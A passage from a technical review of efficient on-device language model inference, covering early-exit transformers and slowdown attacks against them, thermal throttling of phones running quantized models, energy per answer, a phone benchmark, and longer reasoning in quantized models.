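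The tests simulated the chip design on the four GLUE tasks with the most data. The simulated chip used up to 7 times less energy than it did when running all twelve layers, and up to 2.5 times less than with ordinary early exit. It used up to 53 times less than an Nvidia Jetson TX2, a small graphics computer, mostly because the chip is specialised. In one MNLI test, early-exit prediction accounted for 21% of the energy saving, and skipping multiplications by zero accounted for 39%.

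Tambe and colleagues also list where inputs leave under ordinary early exit, which gives the speedups that the formula predicts:

| Task | Average exit layer, 1 point of accuracy lost | Speedup by formula | Average exit layer, 5 points lost | Speedup by formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 4.30 | 2.8× | 2.70 | 4.4× |
| QQP | 5.84 | 2.1× | 4.31 | 2.8× |
| QNLI | 8.46 | 1.4× | 5.89 | 2.0× |
| MNLI | 8.55 | 1.4× | 6.89 | 1.7× |

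For the same loss of accuracy, film-review sentences exit the model about twice as early as MNLI's sentence pairs. The speedup reported for an early-exit model therefore depends as much on the dataset as on the model.

### Inputs built to slow a model down

If the saving depends on the input, someone who controls the input can remove it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency*, tested this on DeeBERT, built on BERT and on RoBERTa (a BERT trained for longer on more text), and on PABEE, built on BERT and on ALBERT. They set the exit thresholds so that early exit reduced accuracy by at most 2% or 4%, then altered inputs from eight GLUE evaluation sets. Their method misspells or replaces up to 10% of the words and keeps the versions that exit latest. In one film review, changing only "but" to "bujt" delayed the exit.

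On average the altered inputs removed 80% of the efficiency gain. The paper's tables fit this definition:

share of gain removed = (speedup before − speedup after) ÷ (speedup before − 1)

On SST-2, for example, DeeBERT's speedup fell from 2.40× to 1.10×, which removes 93% of its gain over 1×. A model with a 2× speedup that lost 80% of its gain would drop to 1.2× and take about 67% longer than before. These speedups are based on layer counts, which leave out the classifiers' overhead, so a model at 1.10× could be slower than plain BERT.

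Chen and colleagues compared their method with five older attacks (HotFlip, TextBugger, A2T, PWWS and TextFooler), which alter text to cause wrong answers. For DeeBERT on BERT, with at most 2% of accuracy lost to early exit, the speedups were:

| Task | Original text | Five older attacks | Slowdown attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2.40× | 1.78–2.35× | 1.10× |
| QQP | 2.68× | 2.57–2.77× | 1.25× |
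| QNLI | 1.66× | 1.41–1.63× | 1.08× |
| MNLI | 1.40× | 1.18–1.30× | 1.01× |

They conclude that the older attacks cannot harm efficiency much. That holds for QQP, where some of the altered texts even exited earlier, but on MNLI the same attacks removed 25% to 55% of the gain. Across all eight sets, TextFooler removed about a third of this model's gain. An attack can cause wrong answers without slowing the model, because a model that is confidently wrong still stops early.

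Haque and Yang (2023) reached a similar conclusion for image classifiers in *Dynamic Neural Network is All You Need*. Images altered to cause errors did not significantly increase computation overall, although with one attack on a harder dataset, more than 45% of the altered images left the model more than one exit later than the originals.

The slowdown attack needs access to the model's internals, but keeping them secret gives only partial protection. When Chen and colleagues tried inputs built against one early-exit model on another, the inputs still removed 10% to 55% of the gain. On two tasks, retraining on the attack's own examples raised the average speedup under attack from 1.2× to about 1.8×, compared with 2.25× on unaltered text. A time limit like EdgeBERT's would stop such an input from causing a long wait, but the chip would probably have to use more energy or return a less certain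 answer.

### Ordinary text that is harder or unfamiliar

Even without an attacker, many users will write text unlike the examples developers used to set the threshold. Bajpai and Hanawal trained early-exit models on one dataset and ran them on another for the same kind of task, without changing the threshold. The intermediate classifiers were less confident on the new text, so fewer inputs reached the threshold. DeeBERT's speedup was 2.31× on IMDb's film reviews but only 1.21× on SciTail, a set of science questions. The paper gives no speedups on the original datasets, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the switch to new text.

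It does compare early exit with plain layer removal. A BERT cut to its first six layers has a speedup of 2.00× on any dataset. On SciTail and Quora question pairs, that was faster than all eight early-exit methods with fixed thresholds. The shortened model lost about 1.5 points of accuracy on each dataset, while none of the eight lost more than 1.1. A developer who needed a predictable speed would still have done better with the shorter model.

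CeeBERT, Bajpai and Hanawal's own method, adjusts its exit threshold as new text arrives, without needing labels for that text. It reached speedups of 1.78× on SciTail and 2.15× on the Quora pairs. However, the threshold needs a few thousand inputs to settle, which could take a long time on one person's phone.

*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) measured this more directly on a 28-layer model that chooses among options in a single pass. With one exit at layer 20, the model ran an average of 23.0 layers on familiar data and 28.0 on public datasets, so the reduction disappeared entirely. Its average top probability at that exit had fallen from 36% to 27%, and it almost never reached the threshold for exiting. Allowing exits at every depth from 14 to 27 kept a little of the reduction, with averages of 22.8 layers on familiar data and 27.0 on the public datasets. Rescaling the probabilities at the single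 exit lowered the public average to 26.3 layers, a speedup of less than 1.1×.

A shift in the inputs can also lower accuracy while leaving the speed intact. Dai and colleagues ran language classification on a server with exit thresholds tuned only once, at the start. The median request finished 73.6% sooner, but accuracy was only 86.8%. Constantly retuning the thresholds raised accuracy to 98.3% but cut the time saving to 26.6%. Much of the original speedup had come from inputs that exited too early.

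Both failures occur when a model's confidence no longer matches its accuracy. Mehra, Seto and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-Exit Models under Common Corruptions*, found the same in image classifiers given degraded pictures. Some pictures exited before reaching a point where the model would have classified them correctly, and others continued past an exit with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. Compression can also shift a model's confidence, so an exit threshold chosen before quantization may not suit the quantized model.

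These studies counted layers or used server hardware, so they don't show how much the models would slow down on a phone. They suggest that an early-exit model can lose most of its speedup on ordinary unfamiliar text, without any deliberate attack.

### Early exit in models that write text

In principle, early exit should suit text generation, because the processor does not have to read the weights of skipped layers. But each layer also caches results that later tokens need, so a token that exits at layer 4 of 16 leaves no cache entries for layers 5 to 16. If the next token uses those layers, the program has to recompute the missing entries, approximate them or do without them.

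In *River-LLM*, Shen and Zou (2026) estimated that ideal exits could make Llama 3.2 1B, a 16-layer model, 3.3 times as fast on school maths problems. They allowed a 6% drop in accuracy and assumed that filling the cache and choosing the exit took no time. When they tested existing ways of handling the cache, the real speedups were marginal.

Their own method sends a token that exits early through 4-bit copies of the remaining layers, which fill the cache as they run. On a data-centre graphics card, the method was 1.53 to 2.16 times as fast as the full-precision model. The results for Llama 3.1 8B on the maths problems show how much of that comes from quantization:

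| Version | Tokens per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 25.3 | 78.2% |
| All layers in 4 bits, method HQQ | 47.5 | 69.8% |
| Early exit into 4-bit layers, HQQ | 45.0 | 74.4% |
| All layers in 4 bits, method AWQ | 48.1 | 76.2% |
| Early exit into 4-bit layers, AWQ | 46.9 | 77.3% |

In the HQQ version, tokens left the full-precision layers after about 3 of 32 on average, so most of the model ran quantized. Starting in full precision recovered 4.6 points of accuracy with HQQ but only 1.1 with AWQ, the better quantization method. A phone that already stores its whole model in 4 bits would have no faster copy to switch to.

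Stopping at a middle layer works badly. In *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026), a 24-layer model that produced every token from layer 12 had a perplexity of 178, against 1.70 for the full model. The text from layer 12 stayed coherent for a median of about eight tokens. Generation therefore needs a way to fall back to the full network, which keeps the speedups modest. Confidence in the early layers is also a poor guide to when to exit. In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025), models were often overconfident in wrong answers at those layers. They were allowed to exit only from layer 16 of 32 onwards, which caps the speedup at 2×.

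Newer models seem able to skip even fewer layers. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured the most layers that each of six models could skip while losing no more than 5% accuracy. The exit test gave the models an unrealistic advantage by comparing each layer's output with the final layer's. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, Llama 2 7B, from 2023, skipped 4.7% of its layers, while Llama 3 8B skipped 0.18% and Qwen3-8B 0.10%. The best result, 7.3% for OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open model, would give a speedup of at most 1.08×.

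This is far below Shen and Zou's 3.3×, mainly because Wei and colleagues used models as released and read the answer from a middle layer, while Shen and Zou's estimate relied on extra layers already trained to complete the prediction. Extra training might recover some of the gain. Wei and colleagues also found more room for early exit in models above 20 billion parameters and in models without instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Phone assistants usually run small, instruction-tuned models, which had less room for early exit.

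## Quantized models on phones and small boards under sustained use

Quantization saves the same amount of work on every token, unlike early exit, whose savings depend on the text. But a phone that generates one long answer after another can still heat up and slow down, and many speed tests stop before that happens. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) kept four devices running for 20 answers.

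### Twenty long answers in a row

The researchers ran a 4-bit quantized version of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, on four devices: an iPhone 16 Pro, a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra, a battery-powered laptop with an Nvidia RTX 4050 graphics card, and a Raspberry Pi 5. The Raspberry Pi is a bare single-board computer, so they added a Hailo-10H, a separate AI chip with its own memory.

Each device rested for ten minutes in a room at about 22 °C and wrote one practice answer. It then received the same 258-token prompt for a long essay on consciousness 20 times, with a one-second pause between runs. The model always chose its most likely next token, so each device wrote the same essay every time, and changes in speed came from the device.

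| | iPhone 16 Pro | Galaxy S24 Ultra | Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-10H | RTX 4050 laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in each answer | 819 | 646 | 564 | 1,789 |
| Fastest run, tokens per second | 40.5 | 12.2 | 6.92 | 138.9 |
| Sustained speed, tokens per second | 23.7 | 10.4 | 6.91 | 131.7 |
| Loss from the fastest run | 41.5% | 15% | under 0.1% | 5% |
| Time to read the prompt | 0.5 s | 91 s | 1.3 s | 2.0 s |
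| Average power | no reading | 1.6 W | 1.9 W | 34 W |
| Chip temperature | no reading | 61–69 °C | 56–60 °C | 55–70 °C |

(Sustained speed is the average of the last four runs on the iPhone, the last 13 on the Galaxy and the last 19 on the other two. Apple gives apps no power or temperature readings, only a label such as "Warm" or "Hot".)

The iPhone was much faster than the Galaxy but lost a much larger share of its speed. It averaged 36.8 tokens per second over its first two answers, settled near 25 by the fourth, and averaged 23.7 over the last four, when its thermal state was labeled "Hot". A 41.5% loss of speed makes the same answer take 71% longer, so an essay that took 20 seconds at the start took 35 seconds at the end. The first two answers took about 45 seconds in total, so the phone ran near its top speed for less than a minute.

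### How heat slows a phone

Engineers call this heat throttling, and it works as follows:

1. The chip turns the power it draws into heat.
2. A phone relies on its case to pass that heat to the air. A busy chip produces heat faster than the case can shed it, so the chip gets hotter.
3. Sensors track the temperature, and the phone's software compares it with limits that protect the chip and the user's skin.
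4. Near a limit, the software lowers the chip's clock speed and voltage. The chip does less work per second and draws less power.
5. The speed falls until the phone sheds heat as fast as the chip produces it. After that, temperature and speed stay roughly level. This level is the plateau.

A simple formula gives the power that a phone can keep up:

sustainable power = (temperature limit − air temperature) ÷ thermal resistance

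Thermal resistance is how many degrees the chip warms for each watt it draws. As an invented example, if the temperature limit is 70 °C and the resistance is 12 °C per watt, the phone can sustain 4 watts in a 22 °C room but only 3 watts at 34 °C. Tummalapalli and colleagues tested at 22 °C, so the same phones would probably settle at lower speeds on a hot day.

The plateau speed then depends on how much energy each token needs:

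plateau speed = sustainable power ÷ energy per token

If a phone can sustain 4 watts and a quantized model uses 0.2 joules per token, it generates 20 tokens per second. If the unquantized model needed 0.4 joules per token, it would generate 10. When heat limits a phone's power, quantization should therefore speed up decoding by about the same factor as it cuts energy per token, which may differ from its speedup on a cool phone. This calculation is simplified, since lowering the clock speed also reduces the energy per token.

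None of the phone studies in this section tested the prediction, because none ran an unquantized model until the phone was hot. The iPhone result therefore shows how fast a compressed model runs once the phone is hot, but not how much of the speedup from compression remains.

For long sessions, the plateau is still the more useful speed. If the iPhone had kept its best speed for ten minutes, it would have generated about 24,000 tokens. At the speeds the researchers measured, it would generate roughly 15,500, so a forecast based on the best run would be more than 50% too high. The gap between the two phones also narrows, from 3.3× in their fastest runs to 2.3× on the plateau. For someone who asks one short question every half hour, the speed of a cool phone is the right figure.

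### What kept the Galaxy's loss to 15%

Tummalapalli and colleagues chose the Galaxy's settings to limit heat. In earlier runs without those settings, Android had forced the graphics processor down to a minimum clock speed. For the reported runs, they kept the display off and made the phone read the prompt in chunks of 128 tokens to spread out the work and reduce the burst of heat at the start of each answer. They also capped the model's working memory at 2,048 tokens, as on all four devices.

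The small chunks slowed prompt processing so much that the phone took 91 seconds to read about 270 tokens, a slower rate than it generated text. The researchers blame the software and the chunk size and do not consider the figure a fair measure of the chip. Each answer took about 151 seconds, and 60% of that time passed before the first word appeared. The researchers expect apps that stream answers to a reader to hit the earlier, harsher throttling, because those apps also need the display on.

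The Galaxy's 15% is also a comparison between two warm states. Its fastest runs were the fourth and fifth, after more than seven minutes of work, when the graphics processor briefly ran at 1,000 MHz before dropping to 720–770 MHz. The iPhone's fastest run came at the start, so its 41.5% includes the whole drop from cool to hot. The Galaxy also may not have finished slowing down, since its last run was its slowest, at 9.55 tokens per second, 22% below its best.

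The two phones differ in software, settings and answer length, and the researchers tested one unit of each. The results are good evidence that heat can reduce a phone's speed by two fifths, but weak evidence that Samsung phones throttle less than iPhones.

### How close the devices come to their memory limit

Memory bandwidth divided by file size sets a ceiling on decode speed. Tummalapalli and colleagues do not report the bandwidth of their phones. A rough estimate can borrow the 60 GB per second that Cai and colleagues measured on a Xiaomi 15. For the file size, Husom, Goknil and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable LLM Inference for Edge AI*, list a 4-bit version of the same Qwen model at 892 MB. The ceiling is then:

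60 GB per second ÷ 0.892 GB per token ≈ 67 tokens per second

The iPhone reached 60% of that figure in its best run and leveled off at 35%. The Galaxy reached 18% at best. Even if the Galaxy's memory bandwidth were only half the Xiaomi's, its ceiling would be 34 tokens per second, nearly three times its fastest run. Memory therefore probably didn't limit the Galaxy's speed, and the software that ran the model on its graphics processor is a more likely cause of the slow results.

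The same arithmetic helps explain the Hailo's steady 6.9 tokens per second. Reading 892 MB for each token at that speed requires a bandwidth of 6.2 GB per second. The Raspberry Pi's link to the Hailo carries only about 0.4 GB per second, which would allow about one token every two seconds. The weights must therefore stay in the Hailo's own memory, which Tummalapalli and colleagues identify as the bottleneck. The test result is close to the 6.82 tokens per second that Hailo publishes for this model. The chip stayed cool and its speed hardly varied, but a 500-token reply took 72 seconds. That may be acceptable for summarizing documents in the background, but it is slow for a conversation.

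### When pruning makes the file larger

The ceiling on speed depends on the file the device loads, which helps explain why the pruned models in *Large Models for Small Devices* ran more slowly than the originals. Pruning made the 16-bit files slightly smaller, but the devices ran 4-bit versions. Removing 1% of the feed-forward channels in Qwen3.5 0.8B increased its 4-bit file from 508 MB to 612 MB. The 4-bit file for TinyLlama, another small model, grew by 49%.

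The cause is the 4-bit format, which packs weights in blocks of 256. The percentages in the paper imply that each Qwen layer had 3,584 channels, exactly 14 blocks. Removing 36 channels leaves 3,548, which doesn't divide evenly, so the program stored the affected weights at higher precision. At 60 GB per second, the larger file would reduce the maximum speed from 118 to 98 tokens per second. By the same arithmetic, removing 256 channels per layer, instead of the 252 removed in the 7% version, would have left 13 full blocks and avoided the problem.

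Better alignment would not have prevented the accuracy loss. Removing 7% of the channels, which made up about 2.5% of the model's size at 16 bits, cut F1 on SQuAD from 84.1 to 21.6 on a laptop graphics card and from 86.3 to 23.1 on a processor. Removing 1% of the channels lowered the graphics-card score to 64.6. Some of the loss came from longer answers, which grew from 29 to 61 characters on average, because F1 penalises extra words. The longer answers and the larger file also raised the time per answer on the processor from 0.78 to 1.19 seconds.

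Brief further training brought the 7% version back to an F1 of 43.0. The researchers chose which channels to remove by the size of their weights alone, and a more careful method might do less damage. Still, their results are strong evidence against assuming that pruning a small percentage of a small model this way is harmless.

File size was a poor guide to waiting time for the unpruned models. The three 4-bit files ranged from 508 to 769 MB. A short answer took on average 0.13 seconds on the graphics card, 0.61 seconds on the processor and 8.9 seconds on a Raspberry Pi 4B.

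### Energy per answer

The energy that an answer uses has the same two parts as its time:

energy per answer = energy to read the prompt + output tokens × energy per output token

Studies often divide total energy by the number of output tokens, which makes short answers look inefficient because the energy used to process the prompt is spread over only a few tokens. In Husom and colleagues' tests, reasoning questions with 15-token answers used 11.9 joules per token, while coding tasks with 162-token answers used 1.9.

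They ran 28 versions of four small models on a Raspberry Pi 4, a board with 4 GB of memory. A power meter sat between the board and its supply, and they subtracted the 2.85 watts that the board draws when idle. The results for Llama 3.2 1B, averaged over five sets of questions, show why energy per token is a poor guide to battery use:

| Bits per weight | Energy per answer | Average answer | Correct answers |
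|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 159 J | 18 tokens | 29% |
| 8 | 76 J | 20 tokens | 35% |
| 4 (average of four formats) | 84 J | 28 tokens | 30–39% |
| 3 (average of three formats) | 101 J | 42 tokens | 17–20% |

Going from 16 to 8 bits halved the energy per answer, but going lower saved no more. The 4-bit and 3-bit versions wrote longer answers, which also happens with quantized reasoning models. The smaller Qwen 2.5 0.5B showed the same trend, using 92 joules per answer at 16 bits, 42 at 8, 50 at 4 and 52 at 3.

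The study's headline result is a cut of up to 79% in energy per token, from 17.6 joules for the 16-bit Llama to 3.75 for one 3-bit version. But the 3-bit version wrote about four times as many tokens per answer and got 18% of the questions right, against 29% for the 16-bit model. Multiplying energy per token by answer length for each question set suggests that the 3-bit version used at least as much energy per answer. The paper also gives noticeably lower energy figures for some versions where it compares energy with accuracy, so the ratios are safer to use than the exact joules.

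Husom and colleagues also report that quantization cut latency by up to 69% (a speedup of up to 3.2×), with smaller gains at the lowest precisions. This is the most direct evidence in this section that quantization's speedup carries over to a small board, because they also tested an unquantized version of the model on the same machine.

Phones make that comparison harder, since many unquantized models do not fit in their memory. *PALMBENCH* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared 3-bit with 4-bit models on six phones and two small boards, using a thermal camera and a USB power meter. The phones used 10 to 15 milliwatt-hours per test, and the boards used 80 to 100. At 4 bits, the phones peaked at 46 to 55 °C and the boards at 70 to 75 °C. The camera measured the outside of each device, so these temperatures are not comparable with the chip readings from the S24 Ultra.

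Li and colleagues state that the 4-bit model used 25.2% more power than the 3-bit one, but in their table the difference is 1% on a Pixel 7, 29% on an iPhone 15 Pro, and 12% on average across the eight devices. The table's caption also refers to an 8-billion-parameter Llama, while its rows are labeled as a 3-billion-parameter one. The safest reading is that dropping from 4 bits to 3 saves some energy, but hardly any on some phones. It also lowers quality. In the same study, an 8-billion-parameter Llama gave made-up answers 37.5% of the time at 3 bits and about 9% to 12% at 4 bits, depending on the method.

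*Sustainability Is Not Linear* compared two 4-bit formats on a Galaxy S25 Ultra, using only the phone's CPU. The researchers ran eight models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters 30 times in each format and subtracted the phone's idle power from the energy measurements. A summary of up to 100 tokens used about 50 joules with the smallest model and more than 300 with the largest. IQ4_XS, the format that took less memory, used slightly more energy and time than the other, probably because the CPU had to do extra work to unpack the weights.

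The researchers conclude from this that a model's architecture, not its quantization scheme, decides battery life. Their data support that only for a choice between two 4-bit formats. They did not measure an unquantized model, and going from 16 to 8 bits halved energy use on Husom and colleagues' Raspberry Pi. The evidence on architecture is stronger. OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, has almost 7 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token, and it ranked second of the eight models in both speed and energy. It still needs enough memory to hold all its weights.

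Tummalapalli and colleagues report 0.14 joules per token for the Galaxy S24 Ultra on its plateau, 0.27 for the Raspberry Pi with the Hailo and 0.30 for the laptop. They warn that these numbers are hard to compare. The Galaxy figure excludes the 91 seconds the phone spent reading the prompt. With that time included, the full answer took about 240 joules at the phone's average power of 1.6 watts, or 0.37 joules per generated token. The laptop figure covers only the graphics card.

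A bigger problem is that the Raspberry Pi's average of 1.87 watts, which the researchers describe as the power of the whole system, is below the 3.5 watts they list for the same system when idle. At 3.5 watts, each token would take at least 0.5 joules. Their claim that the Hailo matches the laptop's efficiency therefore relies on a measurement that probably left out part of the system's power.

Battery percentage is a cruder measure, but it includes the whole phone's energy use. Generating twenty essays used 5% of the iPhone's charge and 7% of the Galaxy's, which projects to roughly 400 and 285 essays per full charge. Phones report charge in whole percentage points, so either projection could be off by a fifth.

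### The Artificial Analysis phone benchmark

Phone owners who compare models are more likely to meet a ranking than a research paper. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched one in August 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) lists what it measures:

- **Speed:** the total time to read a 1,024-token prompt and write a 256-token answer on a real phone, in a climate-controlled room.
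- **Memory:** the peak use during the test.
- **Answer quality:** the average of five tests, which cover using software tools, following instructions, factual knowledge, graduate-level science and competition mathematics.

The speed and quality tests use the same file, quantized to 4 bits or fewer, whereas many other comparisons test quality at full precision and speed on a compressed version.

At launch, 33 of the 41 files ran on an iPhone 17 Pro, taking from 0.9 to 26.7 seconds to answer. Two models tied for the best quality score, 63, but LFM2.5-2.6B answered in 8.0 seconds and Nanbeige4.2-3B in 21.4. Artificial Analysis also calculated scores with each answer limited to 60 seconds of writing. LFM2.5-2.6B dropped to 38, and Nanbeige4.2-3B, whose reasoning rarely finished in time, dropped to 18. LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a mixture-of-experts model, ranked first with 47.

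Liquid AI, which develops and sells small models, built and runs the speed test. Its own LFM models are three of the six that no other model beat on both speed and quality. Artificial Analysis ran the quality tests itself and says it independently validated Liquid AI's method. Liquid AI has published the code for the speed test, so competitors can check the results. Its commercial interest is a reason to check them, but nothing in the published figures suggests they are wrong.

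Heat is a more practical limitation. Even the slowest model finished in less than 27 seconds, before the iPhone 16 Pro had settled at its lower speed in the sustained test. The 60-second scores multiply a model's measured speed by 60, so they assume the phone doesn't slow down within the minute. Artificial Analysis estimates that 64,000 tokens at 55 per second would take more than twenty minutes. If the iPhone 17 Pro lost as much speed as the 16 Pro, the wait would be closer to 35 minutes. The newer phone may cool itself better, but the launch results do not include a sustained test.

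### How closely the tests resemble real use

| Study | Prompts | Answers | Pause between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tummalapalli and colleagues | one essay request, 258 tokens | 564–1,789 tokens | 1 second |
| *Sustainability Is Not Linear* | one summary request, 93–119 tokens | up to 100 tokens | 200 seconds |
| Husom and colleagues | 964 questions from five test sets | 8–22 tokens on average, 162 for code | not stated |
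| *Large Models for Small Devices* | 100 questions from each of three test sets | mostly a few words | not stated |
| Li and colleagues | questions from SQuAD and other test sets | not stated | not stated |
| Artificial Analysis, speed test | one 1,024-token prompt | 256 tokens | not stated |

The essay request comes closest in length to a demanding chat, but it is a single prompt, and the one-second pause between requests is much shorter than in a conversation. An 819-token essay has about 600 words, which take two or three minutes to read, and a phone would cool somewhat in that time. The test better represents software that sends requests without waiting for a person, such as an agent working through a folder of documents.

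Tummalapalli and colleagues rate the iPhone as suitable for 5 to 10 requests an hour and unsuitable for more than 20, but they tested neither rate, so these ratings are extrapolations. Twenty requests an hour would leave more than two minutes of rest after each 35-second answer. The phone energy study used a 200-second rest to return its phone to its starting temperature, although its answers were much shorter. The iPhone might therefore do better at 20 requests an hour than its rating suggests.

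The Galaxy S25 Ultra energy study has the opposite bias. Its long rests and short answers keep the phone cool in every run, and a prompt of about 100 tokens fits only a paragraph of text to summarize. Its figures would suit someone who asks for an occasional short summary. In a long conversation, the model would also have to process earlier messages, which would add time and energy that the study did not measure.

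Husom and colleagues used the greatest variety of tasks, but they told the models to print only the answer, and real users often want an explanation too. The instruction also stopped the models from writing out their working, which probably contributed to the low scores on school maths problems, where no version got more than 13% right. Because the answers were only about ten tokens long, reading the prompt took a large share of the time and energy, so the savings may not match those for a long reply.

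The wording of a prompt can matter more than the device. *Large Models for Small Devices* tested the same 4-bit TinyLlama on the same 100 SQuAD questions and the same graphics card with two different instructions. F1 was 55.3 when the instruction was to use no extra words and 17.1 when it was to answer with a single word or phrase. People word their requests to a phone assistant in many more than two ways, so a score from one fixed template is a poor guide to the answers they will get.

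None of the six studies replayed a log of phone users' requests with their original timing. The closest substitute is Natural Questions, a set of real questions that people typed into Google, which two of the studies used. Li and colleagues used it to compare quantized models' answers with those of the original, and found that the answers from 4-bit models mostly matched. Search queries are usually short, though, and each one stands alone, so the set has no follow-up questions and no record of how long people waited before asking again.

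## Quantized reasoning models that write longer answers

Most speed tests on phones fix the length of the answer or use questions that can be answered in a few words. Reasoning models are harder to time because developers train them to write out their working before they answer. The working can run to thousands of tokens, which many apps hide from the user. The wait depends on that length as much as on the time per token, so a method that speeds up every token can still make the user wait longer if it makes the model write more.

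### How much longer the working gets

Lian and colleagues measured the working of open reasoning models before and after quantization. They chose Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14 billion parameters) and Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. They rounded the weights to 4 or 3 bits with several post-training methods. Each version answered 100 questions from each of eight benchmarks, plus all 30 problems from AIME 2025, a US mathematics competition. Six of the nine benchmarks call for long reasoning, and for those the researchers calculated a token inflation ratio:

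inflation = (average tokens of working, quantized − average tokens of working, original) ÷ average tokens of working, original

Inflation is the percentage increase in the average number of tokens a model writes before its final answer. If the 16-bit original averages 2,000 tokens and the quantized version averages 2,500, inflation is 25%. The table gives the mean over the six reasoning benchmarks.

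| Method | Qwen3-4B, 4 bits | Qwen3-4B, 3 bits | Qwen3-30B, 4 bits | Qwen3-30B, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 42.5% | – | 43.0% | – |
| AWQ | 8.2% | 276.1% | 14.4% | 32.8% |
| GPTQ | 12.0% | 48.7% | 3.7% | 19.0% |
| HQQ | 6.0% | 292.1% | 3.9% | 60.1% |
| ParoQuant | 4.7% | 24.5% | – | – |

AWQ protects the weights that matter most to a layer's output, and GPTQ picks rounded weights that reproduce the output as closely as possible. HQQ works without calibration data. ParoQuant rotates pairs of weight channels to even out large values before rounding.

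At 4 bits, quantization made Qwen3-4B's answers longer but barely changed its accuracy. The model averaged 72.5% on the six reasoning benchmarks at 16 bits, 71.6% with 4-bit GPTQ and 73.2% with 4-bit AWQ. At 3 bits, accuracy fell too, with AWQ's average dropping to 45.7%. On MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, AWQ's average reasoning length grew from 4,692 tokens to 49,609 while accuracy dropped from 92% to 41%. An average that long probably means that many answers continued until they reached a length limit. The two programming benchmarks account for much of AWQ's 276% average increase in length at 3 bits, which would be 85% without them.

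Runaway failures explain only part of the inflation in answer length. Lian and colleagues found that the inflation was larger on questions the 16-bit Qwen3-30B had answered correctly than on those it had got wrong. On MBPP, most answers from the 3-bit GPTQ versions had more steps than the original models' answers, and more of the steps nearly repeated another one.

The researchers also tested the model on calling software tools over several turns. With 4-bit GPTQ, Qwen3-4B wrote 13.3% more reasoning but made about as many tool calls (7.85 against 7.56). At 3 bits its reasoning was hardly longer than at 4, but accuracy fell from 52.1% to 31.4%. Each step was limited to 4,096 reasoning tokens, which may have cut off the longest answers and hidden some of the increase in length.

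The samples are small. With 100 questions, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about six points either way, and one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. Some results also look wrong. On LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, the 3-bit ParoQuant version of Qwen3-4B scored 34% against 15% for the original, but rounding the weights is unlikely to have doubled the model's programming ability. Phi-4 scored 0% on the same test because of a formatting mismatch. Lian and colleagues list no token counts for Phi-4, so every token inflation figure comes from two Qwen3 models.

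They also had the models always choose the most likely next token, which removes chance from the comparison but may lengthen their reasoning. Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) tested a 2-bit Qwen3-32B in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*. It averaged 10,248 tokens when it always chose the most likely token and 7,325 with the random sampling the developers recommend.

A better check on the 4-bit results comes from Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, who used ordinary sampling, different models and full benchmarks, including 500 competition mathematics problems. Here is how the average length of the working changed at 4 bits:

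| Model | GPTQ | AWQ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | +10% | +16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | +7% | +4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | −1% | +4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | −4% | −2% |
| QwQ 32B | +2% | +5% |

Both studies suggest that a good 4-bit method barely lengthens a large model's reasoning but lengthens a small model's by roughly 5% to 15%. At 3 bits, small models can fail badly, and results depend heavily on the method.

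### The break-even rule

When a model writes thousands of tokens, the time it takes to read the prompt hardly matters. Quantization divides the time per token by its speedup and multiplies the number of tokens by 1 + inflation. Hence:

net speedup = per-token speedup ÷ (1 + inflation)

Longer answers cancel a quantized model's per-token speedup when the number of tokens grows by the same percentage as the speed. A 1.2× speedup is lost when answers are 20% longer, and a 1.4× speedup when they are 40% longer.

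Lian and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B took 285 seconds at 16 bits to work through BBH, a mixed set of multi-step reasoning puzzles, and 292 seconds at 4 bits. In a separate test with 128-token outputs, the same kind of 4-bit software had produced tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as the 16-bit version. By the rule, answers 23% to 43% longer would account for the lost time. Lian and colleagues don't name the method behind the 292 seconds, but GPTQ's answers on BBH were 27.8% longer, which is inside that range, and its accuracy matched the original's 87%.

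Two other 4-bit versions of the same model on the same benchmark show how far apart the outcomes can be:

| Qwen3-4B on BBH, 4 bits | AWQ | Plain rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Average working (original: 2,674 tokens) | 2,866 tokens | 5,470 tokens |
| Inflation | 7.2% | 104.6% |
| Net speedup if tokens come 1.2× as fast | 1.12× | 0.59× |
| Net speedup if tokens come 1.4× as fast | 1.31× | 0.68× |
| Accuracy (original: 87%) | 89% | 84% |

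Quantization with AWQ still saves time. With plain rounding, the 4-bit model takes 46% to 70% longer than the original, although its file is the same size as AWQ's and its accuracy is within the margin of error.

Alimaskina and colleagues studied the same trade-off at a lower precision, 2 bits, and estimated total speed from the measured tokens per second and the length of the reasoning. On easy questions, Qwen3-32B kept most of its gain and was an estimated 2.59 times as fast as at 16 bits. But in eight combinations of model and benchmark, most of them with Qwen3-8B, the 2-bit versions often failed to finish their reasoning, and their estimated speed was only 0.23 times the original. Their reasoning had grown from an average of 1,792 tokens to 12,222, a factor of 6.8. The 2-bit Qwen3-8B wrote tokens 1.62 times as fast, and the simple rule of dividing this speedup by the growth in length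 gives 0.24, close to their estimate.

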